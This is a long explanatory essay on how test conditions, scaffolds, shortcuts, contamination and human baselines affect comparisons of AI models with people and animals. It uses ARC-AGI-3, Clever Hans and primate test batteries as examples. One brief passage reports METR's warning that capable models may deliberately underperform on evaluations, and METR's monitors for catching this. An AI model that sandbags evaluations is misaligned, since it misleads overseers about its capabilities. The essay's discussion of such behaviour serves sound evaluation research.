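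Pictures raise the same problem. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. People find the puzzles easy by eye but much harder as lists of numbers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate seeing from reasoning on three similar sets of puzzles. One model described each image in words, and then either the same model or a second one solved the puzzle with the help of the descriptions. The first model saw only one image at a time, so its descriptions couldn't give away a rule that can only be found by comparing several images.

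When one model both wrote the descriptions and used them, its score rose by 11 to 13 points. The gain was far larger when a strong model wrote descriptions for a weak one, on puzzles about which objects make a board light up.

| Describes the images | Solves the puzzle | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No one | LLaVA-1.5 | 22 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5 | 82.5 |
| No one | GPT-4o | 93 |

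GPT-4o and LLaVA scored 71 points apart on these puzzles, but most of that gap appears to come from something other than reasoning ability. When LLaVA reasoned from GPT-4o's descriptions, the gap shrank by about 60 points.

### Instructions, examples and wording

In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues compared people with language models on sentences that nest one clause inside another. In "The keys that the man holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer "man". More nested clauses can put the noun and its verb much further apart. People did better than the models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts to make up for this. Millière and Rathkopf report that the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had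 faced.

The models in that comparison are long out of date, and some newer tests are designed to give people and models the same preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Neither people nor models get instructions for any particular game, and the models are told little more than that they are playing a game and should win.

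Changing even one verb in a test can change the result. In a false-belief test, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and then someone else moves it. The child or model must say where the character will look for it. In the original experiment, from the early 1980s, 57 per cent of children aged four to six and 86 per cent of children aged six to nine correctly chose the old place.

The first false-belief tests of language models gave conflicting results. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved about as many of the problems as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman found that the older GPT-3.5 failed after small changes, such as making a mislabelled bag transparent so that the character in the story could see its contents. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. That is a possible but weak excuse, because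 people write a good deal about what they can see through glass.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 open-weight models without requiring them to answer a question. They gave each model an unfinished sentence and compared the probabilities of the two places as the next word. Their 192 versions of the test included true-belief stories, in which the character watches the move and should look in the new place. Half the sentences began with what the character "thinks" and half with an action, such as where the character "goes to get" the object. The table gives the percentage correct for OLMo 2 13B before any fine-tuning.

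| Story | "goes to get" | "thinks" |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 54 | 94 |
| True belief | 90 | 19 |
| Average | 72 | 56 |

"Thinks" lowers the average score across true-belief and false-belief stories, but a researcher who tested only false beliefs would conclude that it brings out an ability that the other wording hides. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that models learn a pattern in how people use the verbs. Speakers tend to say "Alex thinks" when Alex may be wrong and "Alex knows" when Alex is right, so "thinks" makes a false belief more likely. To test this, they isolated the difference that the verb makes to the internal activity of a smaller OLMo model. When they subtracted that difference, the model did better on true-belief stories with "thinks", as expected if the verb had been biasing it.

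Scoring by probability therefore removed one contextual variable but left another. As Kouwenhoven and colleagues note, the failures on true beliefs don't prove that the models can't reason about beliefs. People show a weaker version of the same pattern. But when a model's answers depend this heavily on one verb, its successes aren't strong evidence that it can reason about beliefs either. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports components in another model, Qwen2.5-14B, that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These components don't seem to be specific to minds, so a fault in them could lower a false-belief score without being a fault in social understanding itself.

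### The form of the answer

An AI system can get no credit for a correct answer because of how the answer is formatted. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks. Its researcher found the problem by reading records of surprising failures, then re-scored those runs. Bie and colleagues marked "1 234" as wrong when the sum was 1234, but accepted a response that contained both the right sum and a wrong one.

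The number of answer options also affects accuracy. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people and 20 vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, on questions about images. For 192 of the questions, it compared a two-option version with the original, which usually had more options. Accuracy was lower on the original version, by 16 to 21 points for people and 18 to 26 points for the models.

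Much of this drop occurs because guesses succeed less often. In the easiest viewing condition, people scored 73.6 per cent with two options, which is what they would score if they knew 47 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest. With the original options, a guess succeeds about a quarter of the time, so the same knowledge would give a score of about 60 per cent, close to the 57.8 per cent they actually scored.

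### Reasoning budget, memory and tools

A standard transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. A problem with many steps, each depending on the last, may need more computation than that, which the model can get by writing out the intermediate steps. Before 2025, researchers usually got models to do this by adding a phrase such as "think step by step" to the prompt. Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, and testers can often set how much reasoning a model does.

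GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on this setting and on the scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores with two scaffolds, as percentages based on how few moves the model needs compared with people. The Standard scaffold lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows long.

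| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points with the Standard scaffold and less than one with the Provider Adapter, where there was hardly any room left to improve. Effort and scaffold interact, as pecks and stimuli did for the pigeons in the matching task. Scores in the Standard column also fall before they rise, so a tester who tried only the two lowest settings would conclude that more reasoning lowers scores.

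The Provider Adapter seems like the fairer comparison with humans, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize now reports results for both the Provider Adapter and the Standard scaffold. The Standard scaffold gives every company's model the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to succeed under them.

The choice of scaffold doesn't always matter. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the elaborate coding scaffolds that their developers had built for them, and found no statistically significant difference from the results with its own simpler scaffolds. When METR resampled its data many times, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex did so in 14.5 per cent. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the result either. More of a resource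 helps only if a shortage of it was causing the failures, and these two models apparently had most of what they needed in METR's default scaffolds.

Tools can greatly affect performance. In the addition experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro made few errors once it could run code, and those came from not using the tool or from miscopying its output. In a third scaffold that let it run programs, GPT-6 Astra wrote a maze solver for one game and software to predict how guards would move. ARC Prize treats scores from that scaffold as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who played the games had neither a code interpreter nor a scratchpad.

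### Variables that only some architectures have

Carrying in addition is hard for a token-by-token model partly because of the order in which it writes. The sum 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, but 44,445 + 55,555 is 100,000, so the last column can change every digit of the answer. A person with a pencil starts from the right, but a language model that answers directly has to write the first digit before any of the others. Diffusion language models start from a masked or noisy passage and refine many positions over several rounds, so they don't have to fix the first digit first. Their score can depend instead on the number of rounds.

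Recurrent models can have another setting, the number of times the model passes its internal state through the same layers before it produces a word. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model by Geiping and colleagues (2025) that was tested on a sentence in which somebody making lamps out of glow sticks and jars needs larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few passes the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. It had written nothing and received no new information in between, so the first answer reflected a shortage of computation. An ordinary transformer lacks this setting because its number of layers is fixed.

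Dual encoders are image models that can't use a question to guide how they process a picture, because they turn the two into lists of numbers separately before comparing them. Most newer vision-language models process the picture and question together. Kang and colleagues found that dual encoders tended to miss the same items as people who had glimpsed the picture for 80 milliseconds and only then seen the question. On average, the newer models' errors were more like those of people who had looked for as long as they wanted. The overlap for dual encoders was about what their low accuracy would predict, so it is only weak evidence that they process pictures like a person at a glance.

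These differences make identical conditions impossible. Giving each system the same number of tokens, refinement rounds and passes does not make the conditions equivalent, just as keeping food from a goldfish and a rat for the same number of hours does not make them equally hungry.

Some failures also have causes that no test condition controls. Small transformers that learn modular addition (clock arithmetic) can develop a correct general method while still storing memorised answers to particular sums. Until further training removes these answers, they interfere with the general method and lower the score on new sums. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic interference. Researchers can detect it by looking inside the network, but not by changing the prompt.

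### Whether the model tries

A model can also fail because it doesn't use the abilities it has. In one of METR's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR's researcher thought that prompting such agents not to give up early might improve them moderately.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that capable models may moderate their performance on evaluations, and says METR has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch this. The report doesn't estimate how often this happens or how much it lowers scores. A test of effort would need to vary effort alone. An experimenter can make a rat try harder by making it hungrier, but the nearest equivalent for a model is often further training on the task, which could teach the ability as well as bring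 it out.

### The people in the comparison

Human scores also depend on test conditions. Kang and colleagues showed people each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and gave the question either before the picture or only afterwards. Average accuracy ranged from 67 per cent, for people who saw the picture briefly and got the question afterwards, to 81 per cent, for people who got the question first and had no time limit. Of the 20 models, 13 beat the first group and only 6 beat the second.

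Most published comparisons leave such details out. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this type and found that 52 gave no human score. Only one stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. For V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, the published human accuracy is 98.95 per cent, but the participants tested by Kang and colleagues reached at most 60.6 per cent. Some of the details in the pictures may have been too small to see on a screen of fixed size. If so, the people failed for reasons other than ability, and a model that beat them may only have had a sharper image.

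In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines used in AI evaluation. As Romero and colleagues summarise it, the review found that studies used small or convenience samples, gave people and models different sets of questions, and did not report uncertainty. Reporting uncertainty matters most when samples are small. If six people out of ten solve a problem, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate in the wider population runs from about 31 to 83 per cent.

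The foundation behind ARC-AGI-3 recruited 486 members of the public to test its games and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Participants had about 20 minutes per game, with a hard limit of 30. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified for the benchmark only if at least two of them solved it. The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that someone solved each game, and a typical participant would score below 100 per cent.

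The efficiency standard is also selective, because it is the median number of moves among only the people who finished the level. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than this on 96 per cent of levels, which makes it more efficient than a typical successful player. The foundation also excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort. That is sensible for measuring what people can do, but a fair comparison would then need a similar rule for a model that stops playing early.

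*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, and what resources they had. It also asks for any differences between the human test and the AI test. These details would let a reader judge how good the baseline is.

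### Revealing an ability or supplying it

A sceptic can reply that with enough hints, examples and software, almost any system will pass, and the ability may then belong to the people who designed the help. The distinction between competence and performance has always been open to this abuse. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) note that even researchers who study humans rarely give independent evidence for the performance limits they invoke.

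Whether a tool supplies the ability being tested depends partly on what the test is meant to measure. A calculator does so in a test of arithmetic, but not in a test of something else that involves arithmetic. Letter-string analogies are a disputed case. If ABC changes to ABE, a solver should change MNO to MNQ. GPT-3-era models did well on such problems, but Lewis and Mitchell found in 2024 that their performance dropped when the problems used a scrambled alphabet. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which those models did badly without a tool. Giving the models a tool that only counts would test this reply. If they then solved the problems, it would show that they had failed because they counted badly, not because they couldn't reason by analogy.

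ARC-AGI-3 has led to a similar dispute. When it launched in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5 per cent. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 without a scaffold from Duke University and 97.1 per cent with it. On another game it scored 0 either way. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that models could perceive the games well enough, and that the scaffold succeeded because of human strategies that don't carry over to new games. But neither game was among the three that the foundation says the scaffold was designed for, so the scaffold did carry over to one new game. It also let the model run code on its record of past moves, which may have made up for poor perception.

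*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, causes most of the failures. In its experiments, a model mistook a gauge of remaining moves for decoration. Software that computed spatial relations between objects improved the model's understanding of the games, as did notes on what each object might be for. The software's help is like better eyesight, but the notes are more suspect because working out what objects are for is part of what the games test.

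The experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests restricting the help so that it can't contain the solution. Their describer, for example, never saw two images together. Extra passes through a recurrent model are safer still, because they add no information. A tester could also use prompt examples that show the format of the task but follow a different rule. If those work as well as relevant examples, the model needed orientation rather than the answer.

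A scaffold needs a stricter test, because it may contain a strategy. Its designers should freeze it before somebody else writes new problems that require the same ability but have different solutions. The tester then runs several models on these problems, with and without the scaffold. Suppose the scaffold raises a strong model's score from 10 to 80 per cent. If a much weaker model rises only from 10 to 15, the strong model is contributing something that the scaffold lacks. If the weaker model rises to 78, either the scaffold supplies most of the solution or both models already had the ability. To find out which, the tester can replace the model with a program that chooses at random. Random play should solve an ARC-AGI-3 level less than once in 10,000 attempts, so if the program still does well inside the scaffold, the scaffold contains the solution.

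## When success does not show the intended ability

A model that passes a test because its scaffold contains the solution has succeeded without the ability the testers meant to measure. Animals can do this too, and the best-known case is a horse called Clever Hans.

Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent four years training a horse named Hans and showed him to the public in 1904. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and he seemed able to add, read, tell the time and recognise tunes. Samhita and Gross (2013) report in *The “Clever Hans Phenomenon” revisited* that Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which counted against the obvious suspicion of a trick. An official commission found no hoax.

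### What Hans was reading

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes comparing trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner didn't. To test reading, for example, he showed Hans number cards that none of the people could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

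| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98 | 8 |
| Finding a written word | 100 | 0 |
| Adding two numbers | 94 | 10 |
| Counting balls | 100 | 0 |

Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so a tired or confused horse should have done badly on both. Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, but his keeper was present and knew the days. Hans failed on more distant dates, whose weekdays the keeper couldn't work out.

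Pfungst then used blinders to test whether Hans was relying on his eyes. With large blinders, Hans was right in 89 per cent of trials when he could still see the questioner and in 6 per cent when he certainly couldn't. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort doesn't explain the failures. Earlier trials with smaller blinders and makeshift screens had been less clear, because Hans kept straining to look round them. In those trials, he was right 24 per cent of the time when he couldn't see the questioner and 72 per cent when nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as unseen, which raises the unseen score to about 53 per cent, and several observers concluded that Hans didn't need to see anyone.

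The signal was a tiny movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the expected number, their heads jerked up a little and he stopped. People didn't know they were making these movements. Once Pfungst had identified the signal, he could make Hans give any answer by moving his own head.

Before Pfungst knew what the signal was, trials in which the questioner did not know the answer had already shown that Hans relied on the questioner, because they removed every cue to the answer that a questioner could give. Von Osten had guessed at one cue, believing that Hans could hear him silently thinking the question. When he tried to block the sound, Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong. Pfungst repeated the experiment, found that Hans still got some answers right, and attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion.

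Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that too many animal studies still get through peer review without proper controls for cues from the experimenter. Samhita and Gross describe experiments in which elephants seemed not to follow Weber's law, which implies that 9 and 10 are harder to tell apart than 1 and 2 because their ratio is closer to one. When other researchers repeated the work with experimenters and keepers who didn't know where the food was or how much there was, the elephants followed the law like other animals.

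### Chimpanzees that didn't need the sample

Hans took his answers from people, but an animal can also pass a test by memorising the answers. In 1967, D. N. Farrer trained three chimpanzees to choose which of four pictures matched a sample, and they scored above 90 per cent. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that the chimpanzees had learnt 17 separate discriminations instead of a matching rule. Bruner, Bogo and Gallegos (1975), in *Picture Memory (Pseudomatching) in the Rhesus Monkey*, put the number of problems at 24 and report that the chimpanzees could still pick the "matching" picture when there was no sample. Shuffling the order of the problems made no difference, but replacing the pictures with their mirror images lowered the scores.

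Bruner and colleagues tried something similar with 21 rhesus monkeys and 40 two-choice problems. In each problem, the correct picture was always the same and always in the same place. Trials without the sample showed that 11 monkeys had memorised the problems, while 10 were matching pictures to the sample. Both groups had learnt equally fast, so neither the scores nor the speed of learning distinguished them. After long practice, another monkey got 98 per cent right on 200 four-choice problems without the sample.

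An animal can score above chance without memorising most of the problems. If it has memorised 14 of 40 and guesses the rest, it will average 14 + 13 = 27 correct, a score that guessing alone would reach only about once in 50 attempts. The remedy was to present each pair of pictures in every arrangement, with each picture sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and to randomise the order. Bruner and colleagues trained 13 monkeys this way from the start, and none relied on memory. The monkeys that had earlier memorised the problems readily switched to matching.

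### Removing one explanation at a time

Blocking one shortcut can open another. In 2000, Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace studied whether macaques could tell how many elements a picture contained. Suppose the elements are dots. If all the dots are the same size, a picture with more dots has more ink, so a monkey could compare the amount of ink without any sense of number. With *n* dots of area *a*, the total inked area is

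$$T = na$$

If the experimenter holds the total area of the dots constant, pictures with more dots have smaller dots, so a monkey can choose by dot size. Varying dot size irregularly breaks that link. Even pictures with the same total area can differ in total perimeter, since four equal round dots have twice the perimeter of one round dot with the same total area. Brannon and Terrace used seven sets of pictures, each designed to guard against a different way of succeeding without using number. A monkey that did well on only one set might be using size or area, but that explanation is much less plausible if it does well on all seven.

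Researchers who study human infants have had the same trouble. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched one puppet help a "climber" up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all of them then reached for the helper. Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only when it had help. In 2012 they moved the bounce to the scenes with the hinderer, and the infants then preferred the hinderer. Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that the original study's first author replied with new experiments in 2015, and that in 2024, 17 years after the original study, a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference.

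### Morgan's canon

No experimenter can test every alternative explanation, so comparative psychologists have often relied on a rule that C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s. Morgan's canon forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a faculty lower on the psychological scale could account for it. In Hans's case, it favours explaining his answers by an ability to notice movement rather than an ability to do arithmetic.

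The objection is that the canon protects against only one kind of error. A researcher who always prefers the lower explanation will rarely credit an animal with an ability it lacks, but will often miss an ability it has, because a lower explanation is nearly always available. Voudouris and colleagues consider both errors dangers in studying animals and AI systems.

Suppose an animal is equally likely to have or lack an ability. It passes the test 90 per cent of the time if it has the ability, and 60 per cent of the time, by a shortcut, if it doesn't. A pass then makes the odds only 3 to 2 that it has the ability. If a control cuts the shortcut's success rate to 10 per cent, a pass makes the odds 9 to 1. Applying Morgan's canon leads to the same conclusion in both cases, because the shortcut could still explain the pass.

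The canon also needs a scale of higher and lower faculties, and nobody has one that covers every kind of mind. Memorising 200 displays isn't obviously a lesser feat than learning one rule. Memorisation is also a more plausible rival explanation for a language model trained on a large part of the internet than for a pigeon.

### A test of transitive inference

If A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C. Psychologists call this step transitive inference, and experimenters have reported it in animals as different as rats and wasps. Rane and colleagues tested it in the language model GPT-4o.

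In the main version, the prompt ranked seven items by comparing the six neighbouring pairs, and the model had to compare every possible pair, including the 15 that weren't in the prompt. The items were animal names in true size order, animal names in reverse size order, or random eight-character strings. Some prompts used the words "bigger than" and others the symbol ">".

Another version followed the standard procedure for animals. GPT-4o chose between two unrelated words and learnt only whether its choice was correct. It had 60 training trials, ten for each neighbouring pair, and mastered each pair within three to five trials. The test then used new pairs of words from the middle of the series. The experimenters left out the two end words because one had always been correct and the other always wrong. Each of the other words had been correct half the time, so past rewards would not reveal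 the answer.

| Items and procedure | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| A against C, or B against D | 100 |
| Animals in true order of size | 97 |
| Random strings | 92 |
| Animals in reverse order | 78 |
| Unrelated words with feedback only | 40 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, and Rane and colleagues regard the last score as roughly chance. They conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability for transitive inference, but the results support a narrower conclusion. The model could have scored 97 per cent by using its knowledge of animal sizes, without any inference, but that knowledge couldn't have helped with random strings, where it still scored 92 per cent. The fall to 78 per cent suggests that its knowledge of real animals interfered with the order in the prompt. Shuffling the pairs would provide a further control, since the model can succeed when they are in order by choosing whichever item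 comes first in the list.

The task with feedback left out the words "bigger than", and with them the reason to expect the items to have an order. Pairwise results don't always produce one. In rock paper scissors, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock doesn't beat paper. GPT-4o may have failed because it did not treat the words as a series. Animals that succeed seem to treat the items as a series, though researchers disagree about whether the animals reason or have only learnt associations.

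The animals and GPT-4o also learned in different ways. Training changes an animal's brain, while GPT-4o had the 60 trials only as text in its prompt. Geerts, Clopath and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers*, compared these two kinds of learning in transformers and found that they generalise very differently on this task. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, found that small transformers trained only on neighbouring pairs generalised to distant pairs. GPT-4o's failure is therefore weak evidence about what transformers can learn.

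The errors are more informative than the total scores. When the prompt stated the order, GPT-4o did better on pairs that were further apart, as people, pigeons and macaques do. A system that worked through the chain one link at a time should find distant pairs harder, because each extra link adds a chance of error. The opposite pattern suggests that GPT-4o was doing something closer to comparing positions on a line. It also made more mistakes on neighbouring pairs near the middle of the list, which psychologists also see in humans and animals. Neither similarity proves that GPT-4o uses the same mechanism as they do.

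### Correct answers from unintended rules

Researchers can also investigate a success by asking how the solver reached the answer. Mitchell's group did this with ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles simpler than ARC's, in which each puzzle is based on one basic concept, such as inside and outside. People and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, had to produce the output grid and state the rule behind it. When the grid was right, people stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the models. The models' other rules either didn't fit the examples or fitted them without using the intended concept.

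The models received each grid as an array of numbers standing for colours. On a puzzle about horizontal and vertical objects, nearly all the people described orientation. Gemini's rule used numerical properties of the colour codes, which a person looking at coloured squares could not have noticed. The rule o3 gave did not fit the examples but happened to produce the right grid.

This difference could reverse a ranking. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of the grids right and a person gets 70 per cent. If 70 per cent of the model's correct grids and 90 per cent of the person's come with the intended rule, the model gives both the correct grid and the intended rule on 56 per cent of the puzzles, and the person does so on 63 per cent.

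A stated rule is only indirect evidence of how anyone solved a puzzle. Mitchell points out that the models' rules almost always matched the grids they produced, including the wrong ones, but a model could write a rule afterwards to fit its grid. An unintended rule does not show an absence of reasoning either, since it is sensible to look for numerical patterns in an array of numbers. Scoring only the grids can also underestimate a model. When the models received images, they sometimes stated the intended rule but failed to apply it because they misjudged the size of the grid.

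Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet in letter-string analogies, which tests a solver's method without requiring the solver to describe it. In other versions, they replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &. People solved the changed problems about as well as the originals, but the models did worse. Without the human scores, the models' drop might only have meant that the new problems were harder.

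### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test items appear in a model's training data, so that the model can recall answers it was supposed to work out. Mitchell says this seems to happen rather often. If a model remembers a fraction *c* of the answers and would solve a fraction *a* of the remaining questions by ability, its expected score is

$$S = c + (1-c)a$$

A model that has memorised a quarter of a test's answers and can solve 60 per cent of the other questions will score 70 per cent (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6). A person of equal ability who has never seen the test will score 60 per cent.

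Even when exact copies of test questions are removed from the training data, a model may piece together an answer from similar questions, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval." Mitchell also cites work finding that GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even though the task was otherwise equivalent. Someone who had fully mastered the task should be less affected by how likely the answer text is.

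Testers can write new questions or change the contents of old ones. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses invented names in a test based on transitive inference, so a model cannot recall the facts and has to rely on the prompt. The model may still have practised thousands of problems of the same form. An experimenter who raises a pigeon in the laboratory knows which displays it has seen, but outside testers seldom know what a language model was trained on.

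Some successes persist when the test changes, so an older model's reliance on shortcuts is not enough reason to dismiss a newer model's success. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tests whether models can answer questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death?" without writing out any steps. Earlier successes on such questions had come largely from memorisation and shortcuts. On a new set, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of two-step questions correctly, and older models did much worse.

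### Why comparisons between architectures suffer most

When two systems have the same architecture and similar training, a shortcut may raise both scores by about the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. If the systems are built differently, only one of them may use the shortcut. The test then lacks measurement invariance, because the system that uses the shortcut scores higher than another of equal ability. Testing more people or running the model more often will make that lead look more certain without removing it.

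Experimenters are also better at spotting shortcuts that they could take themselves. Colours that look new to a person may look familiar to a pigeon. Voudouris and colleagues describe image-recognition networks that rely mostly on superficial features such as texture, and whose accuracy collapses when pictures are changed in ways people can't see. New photographs might be an adequate control against human memory, but they would contain the same kinds of texture, so the networks' shortcut would still work.

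The most useful controls remove the information needed for the intended solution, so the tester doesn't have to guess which other cue the system may be using. Bruner's trials without a sample did this, and a tester can do much the same by giving a model the answer options without the question. If the model still beats chance, either something in the options gives the answers away or the model remembers them. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple features predict the answers to benchmarks for language models. But neither this control nor a new set of puzzles would have revealed that Gemini was using the colour codes in ConceptARC, which Mitchell's group discovered by asking it for the rule.

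## Tests built around human abilities

Experimenters can overlook abilities they don't have, just as they can overlook shortcuts they couldn't take themselves. When they hide food from a dog, for example, they usually try to stop it from using smell, which is how a dog would normally find food. Human abilities influence both which tasks experimenters choose and what counts as doing well on them. Barton and Barrett note in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) that psychologists have asked whether crows are "feathered apes", but never whether apes are wingless crows.

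### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

Humans can do many things that other apes can't, and there are two rival explanations. If humans simply have more general intelligence, young children should beat apes at everything. If humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, young children should beat apes only at social tasks. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They used the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks grouped into six scales. The table gives the percentage correct on each scale.

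| Scale | What the tasks involve | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Keeping track of hidden food as it moves | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | Choosing the larger amount | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | Finding or reaching food by its noise, its shape or a tool | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social learning | Copying a solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | Understanding and giving cues such as pointing | 72 | 57 | 55 |
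| Theory of mind | Following a gaze and seeing what someone is trying to do | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees both averaged 68 per cent on the first three scales, which deal with the physical world. On the three social scales, the children averaged 74 per cent and the chimpanzees 36. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialised social skills and that general intelligence doesn't explain the difference.

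Both averages depend heavily on single tasks. Each scale counts for a third of its average, however many tasks it contains, and the social learning scale has only one task, with three trials. Without it, the children's lead on the social scales falls from 38 points to 20. The tie on the physical scales depends largely on one trial in which the animal or child had to rake in a reward with a stick. Chimpanzees succeeded 74 per cent of the time and children 23 per cent. Without that trial, the children lead on causality by about 80 per cent to 63. Herrmann and colleagues noticed this pattern and acknowledged that the distinctive human skill might be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's minds as a special case.

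The social learning task also used a human standard of success. A person showed how to get food out of a tube, and the animal had to use the same method. An ape that got the food out by its own method would have failed. This standard is reasonable for a test of copying, but not for a test of solving problems with help from others. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, add that children tend to copy adults' actions even when these are unnecessary, and that only the children had a member of their own species to learn from.

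Herrmann and colleagues accepted that having humans build and run the tests was an issue. They replied that earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no significant difference between animals partnered with a human and those partnered with one of their own kind. The apes weren't put off by the situation either, since they were bolder than the children with new people and objects. But they agreed that another battery could have given different results, and said they had chosen social skills that matter for taking part in human culture. Their results are therefore good evidence about whether apes have the skills that children use to learn from adults, but much weaker evidence about how well apes deal with other apes.

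### Lemurs, parrots and ravens

Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, gave the battery to three species of lemur, including mouse lemurs, whose brains are less than a two-hundredth the size of a chimpanzee's. Chimpanzees scored higher overall than all three species on the physical tasks. Scores on the social tasks did not differ significantly among the lemurs, two species of monkey and two of great ape.

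| Task | Guessing (%) | Children | Chimpanzees | Ring-tailed lemurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering which cups hold food | 33 | 91 | 95 | 56 |
| Finding food by the bump it makes | 50 | 83 | 68 | 73 |
| Seeing which cup a person is trying to reach | 50 | 85 | 59 | 84 |
| Raking in food with a stick | – | 23 | 74 | 4 |
| Copying a solution | – | 86 | 10 | 0 |

The third task is meant to test whether an animal understands intentions. A person reaches repeatedly for one of two cups but can't get to it, and the animal then chooses a cup. Ring-tailed lemurs did about as well as children and far better than chimpanzees. Fichtel and colleagues suspect that the lemurs went for the cup near the moving hand, which doesn't require understanding what the person wanted. They find it puzzling that the apes didn't do the same.

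The failures are also hard to interpret. Ring-tailed lemurs follow the gaze of other lemurs, but in the battery they didn't look up significantly more often when a person looked up than when nobody gave a cue. Only one of 55 lemurs completed the stick task, which needs a grip that lemurs don't have.

Parrots did worse than lemurs, although they have passed harder tests elsewhere. Krasheninnikova and colleagues tested 37 parrots of four species, which scored at chance on most tasks. Schubiger and colleagues say the parrots did worse than great apes on both the physical and the social tasks, while Rössler and Auersperg (2022), in *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, say the parrots matched chimpanzees on the social tasks. With so many scores near chance, the comparison with apes may depend on the method of analysis.

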